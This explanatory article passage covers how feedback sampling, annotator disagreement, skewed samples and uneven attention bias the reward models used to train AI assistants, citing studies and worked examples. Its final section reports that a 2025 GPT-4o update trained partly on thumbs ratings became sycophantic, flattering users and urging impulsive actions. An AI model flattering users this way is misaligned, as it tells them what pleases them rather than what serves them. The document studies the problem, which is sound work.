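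*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that the variance models predicted from an item alone correlated moderately with the variance in people's ratings. Items on which people took opposite sides were harder to predict, and the models often underestimated how opposed the ratings were. The study suggests sending items likely to divide opinion to more annotators and items with strong consensus to fewer.

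Such a rule would have many cases to select. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people compared the same responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. These counts leave out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference.

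The researchers also read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The table shows the share of sampled disagreements with each common cause, and one disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
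| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

If an operator asked for feedback more often where people disagree, much of that feedback would therefore be about length and layout. This may be worthwhile if the operator wants to let users choose the length of answers, but it is an inefficient way to find wrong answers.

Contested questions can attract extra requests even if the operator never measures disagreement between people. If *n* people have answered similar questions and a share *p* of them chose A, the variance of the estimate of *p* is

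p × (1 − p) / n

Reward models trained on different random samples of users' answers will differ by roughly the sampling variance of the estimated share of users who prefer an option. With ten answers, that variance is 0.025 for a contested question, where users split evenly, and 0.00475 for a settled one, where they split 95–5. The system would need about 53 answers to the contested question to estimate it as precisely as it estimates the settled one from ten. If the system always asked the question on which its reward models disagreed most, it would therefore collect about five times as many answers to the contested question as to the settled one.

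Some evidence suggests that models' uncertainty follows human disagreement. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared the two across 23 categories of emotion in text. The model's estimate of irreducible uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.49 with how often annotators disagreed on validation data, and 0.34 on test data. But learning collapsed when disagreement between sampled versions of the model determined what to label, while it remained stable when the choice was random. On subjective questions, a system may correctly identify where people disagree and still gain nothing by asking about those cases.

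### What a majority label discards

Datasets often keep only the answer that most annotators chose, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote. This discards the minority's choices and makes the majority's preference look stronger than it is.

Suppose 60% of users prefer the detailed answer in each of many similar pairs. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the detailed answers lead by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. If five people judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, the detailed answer wins about 68% of pairs. A reward model trained on these labels would estimate a lead of 0.77 points, almost twice the true one, so training would reward the assistant more for writing at length.

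Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in trained reward models. On MultiPref pairs with strong agreement, a model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for a model trained on every annotator's choice. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. But both models were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, so training on every choice was not enough for a model to identify where people differ. Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a range of scores for each response.

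Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how the treatment of disagreement affects the trained assistant. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People rated the same response differently in 85.3% of cases. That figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, even between a 4 and a 5. The responses also came from a model without safety filtering, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary conversations.

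The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement among raters in several ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data. The study had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many judgements to learn from.

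Whether this loss matters depends on how the operator uses the labels. *Whose Gold?* compared two groups of annotators who disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked the AI models in the same order. An operator who only wants to know which model is better may therefore lose little by ignoring disagreement. Ignoring it matters more in training, because a reward model learns from the individual items.

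### Differing values or mistakes?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes between noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions and other errors, and disagreement that arises because people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Clearer instructions can reduce noise, but they can't settle how bluntly an assistant should correct someone. Operators can remove that kind of disagreement only by deciding whose view to adopt.

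Labels from a few annotators can't reliably distinguish a real difference of opinion from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators, a 2–1 split may only mean that one of them misread the post. If everyone held the same opinion but each person made a mistake 10% of the time, three annotators would still split 27% of the time. If opinion were truly divided 70–30, they would split 63% of the time, so a single 2–1 result could plausibly come from either. With 20 annotators, the expected minority would be two people in the first case and six in the second, which are easier to tell apart.

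Ratings also vary with the annotators' backgrounds. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Careless clicking would not produce such consistent differences. But agreement on toxicity was low even among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning, ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Group membership therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and it is unclear how much of the rest reflects individual values.

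Some statistical methods treat disagreement as unreliability by design. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability score, β:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A leads by two points, an annotator with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. A low β reasonably describes someone who is tired or lacks expertise. But the model would also give a low β to someone who likes shorter answers than most people do, and a system that directs its questions to reliable annotators would then ask that person less often.

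An ensemble of reward models can be trained to represent disagreement among people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models together so that the share of models favouring a response matched the share of people who did. When these models disagree, people probably do too, and more answers won't make the models converge. Engineers therefore need to know how an ensemble was built before they use its disagreement as a reason to ask users for feedback.

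*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes pick a response without any underlying preference, because the task requires an answer. Such a choice may reflect neither a value nor a mistake. Requests about near-identical drafts seem especially likely to produce these choices, and a rule that counts split votes would select many of those requests.

### The self-feeding chatbot

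A system that waits for signs of dissatisfaction can use something that the other triggers lack, which is the user's reaction. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot for small talk that worked this way:

1. Paid workers chatted with an early version and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. The researchers used 1,000 of these examples to train a satisfaction detector, counting a 1 as dissatisfied and 3 to 5 as satisfied, and leaving out the 2s.
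2. After each message from the user, the detector estimated satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 using that message and the chatbot's previous reply.
3. If the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation continued, and the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate.
4. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. It stored the answer with the conversation up to the point where it had gone wrong, and then asked for a new topic.
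5. The researchers periodically retrained the chatbot on the original data and both kinds of new example.

About half of the answers were lines that the chatbot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, instructions such as telling it to answer the question, or lists of options. The researchers did not clean up the answers before training the chatbot to predict them as a second task, which also improved its conversation.

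The main test measured how often the chatbot picked the correct next line from 20 candidates. The original training data was conversations between people.

| Examples added after deployment | Starting from 20,000 original examples | Starting from 131,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 corrections from dissatisfied users | 37.8% | 45.8% |
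| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users. Each correction addressed a mistake the chatbot had made, so this is good evidence that corrections are useful training data. It is weaker evidence for using dissatisfaction as the trigger, because the comparison doesn't include corrections that the chatbot requested at random moments.

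Hancock and colleagues tested the detector against two rules based on the chatbot's uncertainty. The table shows the better of the two rules, along with a list of common complaint phrases. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the user was dissatisfied, and recall is the share of cases with a dissatisfied user that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot's uncertainty | 39% | 99% |
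| Complaint phrases | 91% | 27% |
| Detector trained on 1,000 examples | 84% | 84% |
| Detector trained on 40,000 examples | 96% | 84% |

The uncertainty rule caught nearly every failure only by flagging nearly everything. When the researchers required at least half of its flags to be correct, it found 4% of the failures. Small talk is a hard case for uncertainty because many different replies can be acceptable, but the result also shows that mistakes are much easier to recognise after the user has reacted.

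Training the detector on forty times as much data made it more precise, but it still missed 16% of dissatisfied cases. Some users presumably give no sign of displeasure in their next message, and a detector that reads only the conversation can't find them. The test also left out replies rated 2, which made detection easier than it would be in practice.

Precision would be lower in a product with fewer dissatisfying conversations. Judging by the results for uncertainty, at most about 38% of the test cases showed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of conversations with the invented assistant. If the 1,000-example detector made errors at the same rates for that assistant, its precision would fall from 84% to about 65%, and about one feedback request in three would go to a satisfied user.

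Later assistants use some of the same signals, but no operator of a large assistant appears to have published a test of asking users for feedback when they seem unhappy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained models to predict thumbs-down reactions and written complaints in its social chat products, but it describes using such signals to develop models, not to decide when to ask for feedback. Nam and colleagues propose flagging strongly worded messages and sending them to engineers, without asking the user anything.

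The small-talk experiment's results may not apply to these products. Its participants were paid to chat and could change the subject without losing anything. A programmer whose code still fails may not want to explain what the assistant should have said, and often won't know. Users may also be unhappy with a correct answer, for example when the assistant says that their plan breaks the law. If the system then asks what it should have said, the user may describe the answer they wanted to hear.

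### A detector in the invented assistant

Suppose the invented assistant has a detector that flags 70% of dissatisfying conversations and 10% of satisfying ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Satisfied | 8,200 | 73,800 | 82,000 |
| Dissatisfied | 12,600 | 5,400 | 18,000 |
| All | 20,800 | 79,200 | 100,000 |

The detector is seven times as likely to flag a dissatisfied user as a satisfied one, yet 39% of the flagged conversations are satisfactory, because satisfied users far outnumber dissatisfied ones. If the system asked in every flagged conversation and everyone replied, measured satisfaction would be 39%, less than half the true 82%.

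The following comparison with the other triggers assumes 2,000 requests and the response rates used earlier (10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied ones).

| Where the system asks | Positive answers | Negative answers | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All conversations, at random | 164 | 72 | 69.5% |
| Hard conversations only | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |
| Flagged conversations only | 79 | 242 | 24.6% |

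The detector produces more complaints than either of the other policies. If it works equally well on both kinds of conversation, it also flags 5,600 of the 8,000 failures in routine conversations, none of which the uncertainty trigger would reach.

The odds formula for volunteered ratings also applies here, with the detector's flagging rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users replacing those users' pressing rates. Comparisons over time are therefore reliable only while both flagging rates stay the same. If engineers improve the detector so that it flags 84% of dissatisfied users, measured satisfaction falls from 39% to 35%, even if the assistant hasn't changed and everyone who is asked replies.

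The system never asks about the 5,400 failures that the detector misses, however many requests the operator sends. These probably include conversations where users gave up without sending another message or were too polite to complain, so the flagged failures are a poor guide to what went wrong in the missed ones. With a minimum asking rate of 1%, the system would send 792 requests in unflagged conversations each week. About 54 of these would reach dissatisfied users, and at a response rate of 20%, about 11 of those users would reply.

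## When does a skewed sample change the values a model learns?

A skewed sample changes the preferences a reward model learns if the model gives the same score to different situations or people, or if users' willingness to answer depends on which response they prefer. Otherwise, the skew makes some learned preferences less precise but not wrong. Comparisons that nobody made are a separate problem because the data contain no evidence about them.

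Suppose the invented assistant sometimes shows a long and a short answer and asks which is better. Users prefer the long answer in 30% of routine conversations and 80% of hard ones. Routine conversations make up 80% of the traffic, so users prefer the long answer in 40% of all conversations.

### When selection depends only on the prompt and the responses

Suppose the operator asks so often in hard conversations that 80% of the recorded choices come from those conversations. Suppose also that, within each kind of conversation, users who prefer the long answer are as likely to reply as users who prefer the short one. Among those who reply, users still choose the long answer 30% of the time in routine conversations and 80% of the time in hard ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of conversation learns both figures correctly.

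The training objective shows why. Write *z* for a prompt together with two responses, A and B. Let *w* be how often that combination comes up in the traffic, *s* the chance that it yields an answer, and *q* the true share of users who prefer A. If *p* is the share the reward model predicts, training minimises

sum over z of w × s × [−q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

The term in brackets is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A reward model that can match every true share therefore minimises all the bracketed terms at once, whatever their weights. The feedback sampling policy affects only *s*, which is part of the weight, so it can't change the solution.

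The skew does affect precision. A representative sample of 1,000 choices has 800 from routine conversations, so the margin of error on the 30% figure is about three percentage points. The skewed sample has only 200 from routine conversations, which doubles the margin to about six points. For hard conversations, the skew reduces the margin from between five and six points to about three, so an operator who cares most about them may want this skew.

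*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the preferences in the data, fitting the model recovers those preferences for essentially every pair that appears in the comparison distribution. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent those scores, and training that reaches the best fit. It also starts from the recorded choices, so it doesn't show that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

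*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) derives similar conditions from causal inference. One of them, unconfoundedness, requires that people's preferences be unrelated to which texts they judge. This condition easily fails in a deployed assistant because users write the prompts whose answers they rate. Medical experts, for example, ask more niche questions and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn which answers experts want to such questions, but not which answers a patient would want to the same questions. This error does little harm while only experts ask these questions, but it does more once the operator sells the product to the public.

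### When one score covers different conversations

If the reward model can't distinguish routine conversations from hard ones, it can learn only one figure for the share of users who prefer long answers. The penalty is lowest when that figure is the average of the true shares for the two kinds of conversation, weighted by how often each kind appears in the data.

| Hard conversations in the data | Learned share preferring long answers | Learned lead of long answers (Bradley–Terry points) |
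|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (representative) | 40% | −0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 |

The learned preference reverses once hard conversations exceed 40% of the data, although no user has changed their mind. Drawing questions at random instead of conversations can be enough to cause this. In the earlier example, that policy sent 42% of the requests to hard conversations. If everyone replied, the reward model would learn that 51% of users prefer long answers.

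An assistant trained on a representative sample would always answer briefly, which suits 60% of users. After training on the sample with 80% hard conversations, it would always answer at length, which suits 40%. If the reward model could distinguish hard conversations from the others, the assistant could adapt its length and suit 72%. A representative sample therefore reduces the harm but doesn't make up for a reward model that can't make this distinction.

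Pukdee and colleagues show what any Bradley–Terry model converges to when it can't match the data. Apart from a scaling factor, they prove that

average penalty = constant + average of KL(q, p)

where the average runs over the comparison distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Karaman used for hotel ratings, here applied to a choice between two options:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

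Training thus finds the closest fit the model can achieve, called a projection, weighting the error on each pair by how often users compared that pair. In the length example, the representative sample gives a divergence of 0.02 for routine conversations and 0.33 for hard ones. When 80% of the conversations in the data are hard, the divergence is 0.34 for routine conversations and 0.03 for hard ones. In each case, the model fits the more common kind of conversation well at the expense of the rarer kind.

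More data of the same sort reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items and two sets of preferences, one that fitted the Bradley–Terry form and one altered so that it didn't. With 128 choices, the predicted shares were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the set that fitted and 10.2 for the altered set. With 131,072 choices, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so much of the remaining error for the altered set came from the form of the model. The experiment confirms which scores training converges to, but it didn't vary how often each pair appeared.

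A reward model built on a large language model can read the prompt, so it could probably distinguish rewording an email from debugging a program. It is less likely to have information about the user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but isn't in the model's input. Its example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training leads the chatbot to mention it less. That slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant. A feedback policy could produce the same result even if the customers were evenly mixed, for example by asking for feedback mainly in the paid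 version of the product.

### When one score covers people who disagree

Disagreement between users can make the comparison distribution matter even for a single prompt, with unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores then rank responses by their average win rate against a random response from the data, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by actual average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved this for training on human feedback, assuming that every pair is equally likely to appear.

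A response's Borda score depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose a user's plan contains a mistake, and the assistant could point it out bluntly, point it out gently, or evade the subject. Six of every ten users rank the replies, from best to worst, as blunt, gentle, evasive. The other four rank them gentle, evasive, blunt. The table shows each reply's average win rate when the blunt and gentle replies are equally common, counting a comparison between identical replies as half a win.

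| Evasive replies among the drafts | Blunt | Gentle | Evasive |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% |
| One third | 56.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% |

Six users in ten prefer the blunt reply to the gentle one, regardless of how many drafts are evasive. The blunt reply gets the highest score when evasive drafts are rare. Once they exceed 20% of the drafts, the gentle reply scores highest because everyone prefers it to the evasive one.

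Halpern and colleagues point out that such shifts can arise by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Engineers can merge exact copies before training, but deciding when two paraphrases count as one response is harder. If the assistant worded its evasive reply in several ways, a procedure that picks distinct drafts could raise that reply's share from 10% to a third.

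Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this sensitivity is unavoidable when even the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model fails to reproduce the preferences. In that case, fitting the model to at least one other mix of the same responses would give different scores (Theorem 2). They prove this by taking a pair whose predicted win rate is wrong and making one of its two responses more common in the data. The wrong prediction then counts for more in the other response's average win rate, so the old scores no longer reproduce that average and must change.

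The theorem assumes unlimited data, a separate score for each response, and two drafts drawn independently from the same source. It establishes that some change in the mix would alter the scores, but not whether a particular sampling policy would alter them or by how much.

Munos and colleagues recommend replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly. In the example, it would learn that 60% prefer blunt to gentle, 60% prefer blunt to evasive and 100% prefer gentle to evasive, however often each pair appeared. They acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect model, the predictions may still be worse for rare pairs. A preference model also wouldn't solve the length example if it had no way to recognise hard conversations, because it would average over the two kinds of conversation just as the reward model does.

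### How much users can lose

A change in scores matters only if it leads to worse answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm by comparing two averages of how much users value the assistant's answers:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value after training

A distortion of 1 means training loses no value, and a distortion of 4 means users get a quarter of the value they could have had. Gölz and colleagues calculate the worst-case distortion over all possible user populations. They assume that each user values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The constant β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. If someone picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

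With that β and no penalty for straying from the assistant's earlier behaviour, their bound on the distortion from training with a reward model is about 5.5, provided the two drafts are drawn independently from one source. Adding the penalty makes the distortion worse, because users may have compared responses that the assistant rarely writes.

The following example, adapted from their proof, shows how. A user asks for a soup recipe. For 95% of users, a full recipe is worth 1, a bare list of ingredients 0.22 and a poem about soup 0. For the other 5%, the poem is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The operator takes the drafts from a strong model that writes full recipes 98% of the time, so nearly every comparison involving a list or a poem is against a full recipe. Lists win 5.0% of those comparisons. Poems win 5.9%, because of the 5% of users who prefer them, so the poem gets a higher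 score than the list.

That would do no harm if the assistant went on to write full recipes, which score highest. But if the assistant is a weaker model that almost never writes one, the penalty keeps it close to that behaviour. It can then choose only between lists and poems, and training pushes it towards poems. Users get an average value of 0.05, whereas lists would have given them about 0.21. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss grows exponentially with β in cases built this way.

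Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any β if the operator selects pairs instead of drawing each draft independently. Many of the policies described earlier select pairs like this. Scale AI's ranking favours pairs of models whose comparison is expected to be most informative, and active learning favours pairs with uncertain or very different predicted scores. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

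Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues propose, trains the assistant so that the preference model predicts no permitted alternative would beat it on average. Its worst-case distortion is about 2.3 when β is 4.6, regardless of how the operator samples the pairs. In this analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as training with a reward model.

These are constructed worst cases, and nobody has measured distortion in a real product. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited choices and training that reaches its optimum. It also does not establish how large the distortion can be when the drafts come from the model that the operator is training. An operator who shows two drafts from the current assistant is roughly in that situation, so the worst results may not apply to the most common design.

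### When answering depends on the preference

Suppose the reward model is flexible enough, but users who prefer the long answer are twice as likely to reply as users who prefer the short one. The odds formula for volunteered ratings still applies, with these two groups' response probabilities in place of the pressing rates. The true share for long answers is 40%, or odds of 0.67. Doubling the odds gives 1.33, so 57% of the replies favour long answers. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the lead of long answers moves from −0.41 to 0.29, a shift of ln 2, or about 0.69. With this ratio, any true share between one third and one half appears as a majority in the replies.

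As with satisfaction ratings, no amount of data corrects this. The earlier argument from the likelihood doesn't apply, because the chance of getting an answer now depends on the choice and is no longer a common weight on both possible choices.

Checking the reward model's fit would not expose the bias either. If the ratio is the same in every comparison between a long and a short answer, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the biased choices exactly by adding 0.69 points to the score of every long answer. It would also predict well when tested on further replies.

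Such a ratio can arise without anyone trying to influence the result. Users in a hurry may prefer short answers and also skip feedback requests. Scale AI's rule that users must skip before they see the two responses can't prevent this bias, because these users are already in a hurry before the responses appear. If the operator could record who was in a hurry, and hurry fully explained the difference, the choices would be missing at random and the operator could correct for it.

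A skewed sample has a different effect on ratings of single responses, which *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) also treats as missing not at random. The invented assistant's thumbs data gave the wrong levels of satisfaction but the right order, and a model can learn the same pattern. If dissatisfied users are always four times as likely as satisfied users to press a button, the log-odds of a thumbs-up fall by ln 4 for every response, so a model that scores responses by their log-odds would still learn the correct gaps between them.

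Ratings misstate the gaps between responses if the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings depend on the response. Suppose a blunt style satisfies 80% of users and a vague style 60%. Users who find an answer too blunt are four times as likely to rate it as satisfied users, while those who find an answer too vague are only as likely to rate it as satisfied users. The blunt style then gets 50% positive ratings and the vague style 60%, so a model trained on the ratings would favour vagueness. An operator therefore needs to know whether some faults prompt more ratings than others, as well as whether dissatisfied users rate more often.

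### When users pay uneven attention

Users who do answer may not have read both responses closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes their choices with an extra factor for attention:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default covers influences unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. The value is what the user would think after considering everything relevant. If attention is the same for every pair, the fitted scores are spread too narrowly or too widely, but their order is right. The order can be wrong if attention varies between pairs.

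Xing gives an example with three responses in which A is better than B and B is better than C. A could be a long, careful answer that users only skim, while B and C are short and easy to compare. In one set of numbers that fits this example, users choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair. But if all three pairs are equally common, B wins 59% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. If users rarely compared B with C, A would come first. Uneven attention thus creates data that no set of scores can reproduce, and the result again depends on the sampling policy.

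A near-even split may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few users noticed. Xing proves that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, because any set of values could produce the same choices given some combination of attention and defaults. A larger reward model or more choices of the same kind therefore wouldn't help. The ambiguity matters most for faults that take effort to find, such as a program that runs but gives the wrong total in rare cases.

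Low attention also makes data less informative. The number of choices needed to establish which of two responses is better grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (attention × difference in value)²

Halving users' attention quadruples the number of choices needed, and no number is enough if users aren't attending. A policy of asking for feedback where users split evenly may mostly select comparisons that they didn't examine.

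Xing analysed votes from real users of Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing measured how much of the variation in the votes was circular, meaning that no single ranking score per model could produce it. The circular share was 4.2%, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone, and a difference that large would be rare if single scores fully explained the votes (p = 0.008). The Bradley–Terry model is therefore slightly wrong for these data. Xing notes that votes from different people on different prompts could also produce circular patterns without any lapse of attention, and the result weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side.

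An experiment on perception gives more direct evidence that people differ in how strongly they respond to the same difference. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on their choices varied sixfold between participants. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that single choices didn't. Judging angles is much simpler than comparing two explanations of a tax rule, where a quick reply may only mean that the user read neither.

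*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentively users compared responses and filtering the training data based on that estimate. Filtering could introduce another skew if attentive users have different tastes from other users. For example, people who read closely may also prefer long answers.

### When nobody compares certain responses

A system that asks for feedback only in hard conversations collects no choices from routine ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two would correctly learn that 80% of users in hard conversations prefer long answers. It would have to extrapolate to routine conversations, and might well favour long answers there too, even though 70% of users in them prefer short ones. The proof by Pukdee and colleagues covers only pairs that appear in the data, so it does not rule out this error.

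Almost every new prompt is absent from the training data, so reward models always have to extrapolate to some extent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this can work if people's preferences depend on a limited set of features, such as accuracy and length, and every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. Even combinations that are possible but rare cause problems.

They showed this with UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses scored separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a known formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the reward models on new examples with either the same correlation or a negative one.

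| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A test on similar data would hardly have revealed the problem, because accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so this amount of overlap is realistic. The true preferences stayed the same throughout, and the model could have separated the two qualities with unlimited data. It lost accuracy because the qualities differed in too few examples. Losing precision can therefore be nearly as harmful in practice as learning the wrong preference.

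A second experiment removed the overlap altogether. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which raters judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to provocative requests for harmlessness. They tested how well three reward models could predict the judgments of a rater concerned with helpfulness on provocative requests, and of a rater concerned with harmlessness on ordinary ones. When the type of request fully determined the rater's aim in the training data, all three models were right less than 55% of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers added training cases that paired each aim with the other type of request. A design intended to separate the aim from the type of request helped most when the two were strongly but not perfectly linked. The labels for the mixed cases were synthetic, and each model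 was given the rater's aim, which an operator usually wouldn't know.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure of such gaps called connectivity, which is high if any two reward functions that differ on the intended conversations would also differ noticeably on the pairs in the training data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

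| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average lead of the better response (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP (choices from Reddit) | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity and gave the least accurate models, but PKU-SafeRLHF had much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF and gave a slightly more accurate model. The four datasets also differ in their raters and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coverage. Still, the gap of about eight points between the safety data and UltraFeedback suggests that it matters which conversations the choices come from.

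Gaps in the data also affect some training methods more than others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys results showing that direct preference optimisation is guaranteed to reach the best behaviour only if the data cover every response the assistant might give. For methods that generate new responses during training, the data need to cover only the responses the best possible assistant would give. The difference arises because direct preference optimisation gets no signal about responses outside its fixed set of pairs, while the other methods can score new responses with a reward model. Those scores are only as good as the reward model's extrapolation.

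The theorems on disagreement treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover extrapolation from one prompt to another. A large reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference learned from coding questions may carry over to health questions. This could spread an error from the conversations an operator samples most to ones it never samples. It could also help, if users like much the same things about a clear explanation in both subjects. The theorems can't show which effect is larger.

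### From scores to behaviour

Training the assistant can turn a small error in a score into a large change in what it writes. If training reaches its optimum, the odds that the assistant writes A instead of B are

odds after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where β is again the constant in direct preference optimisation that controls how close the model stays to its starting version. The table shows the result for an assistant that initially wrote long and short answers equally often.

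| Data behind the scores | Long answers after training, β = 1 | Long answers after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| True preferences (40% prefer long) | 40% | 2% |
| Replies skewed towards long answers (57%) | 57% | 95% |

With β at 1, the assistant's behaviour shifts by 17 points, as the data does. With β at 0.1, the same bias makes the assistant go from almost never writing long answers to almost always writing them. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the change would be smaller. Even an assistant trained on accurate scores can serve a large minority badly. In the first row, 40% of users prefer long answers, but at the lower β the assistant would write them only 2% of the time.

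## What happened when companies trained models on user feedback?

Models trained on user feedback drew more favourable reactions, but some also flattered users or kept saying goodbye. The published accounts rarely show whether these faults came from the sample of users or from what users like.

Three biases in user feedback can distort what a model learns. Users who respond may have different tastes from those who don't. Users may respond mostly at certain moments, such as the end of a conversation, so the model learns to imitate what happens at those moments. Users may also reward something the operator doesn't want, such as flattery. A more representative sample can't remove this last bias, because it would remain even if every user rated every reply.

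### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

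OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

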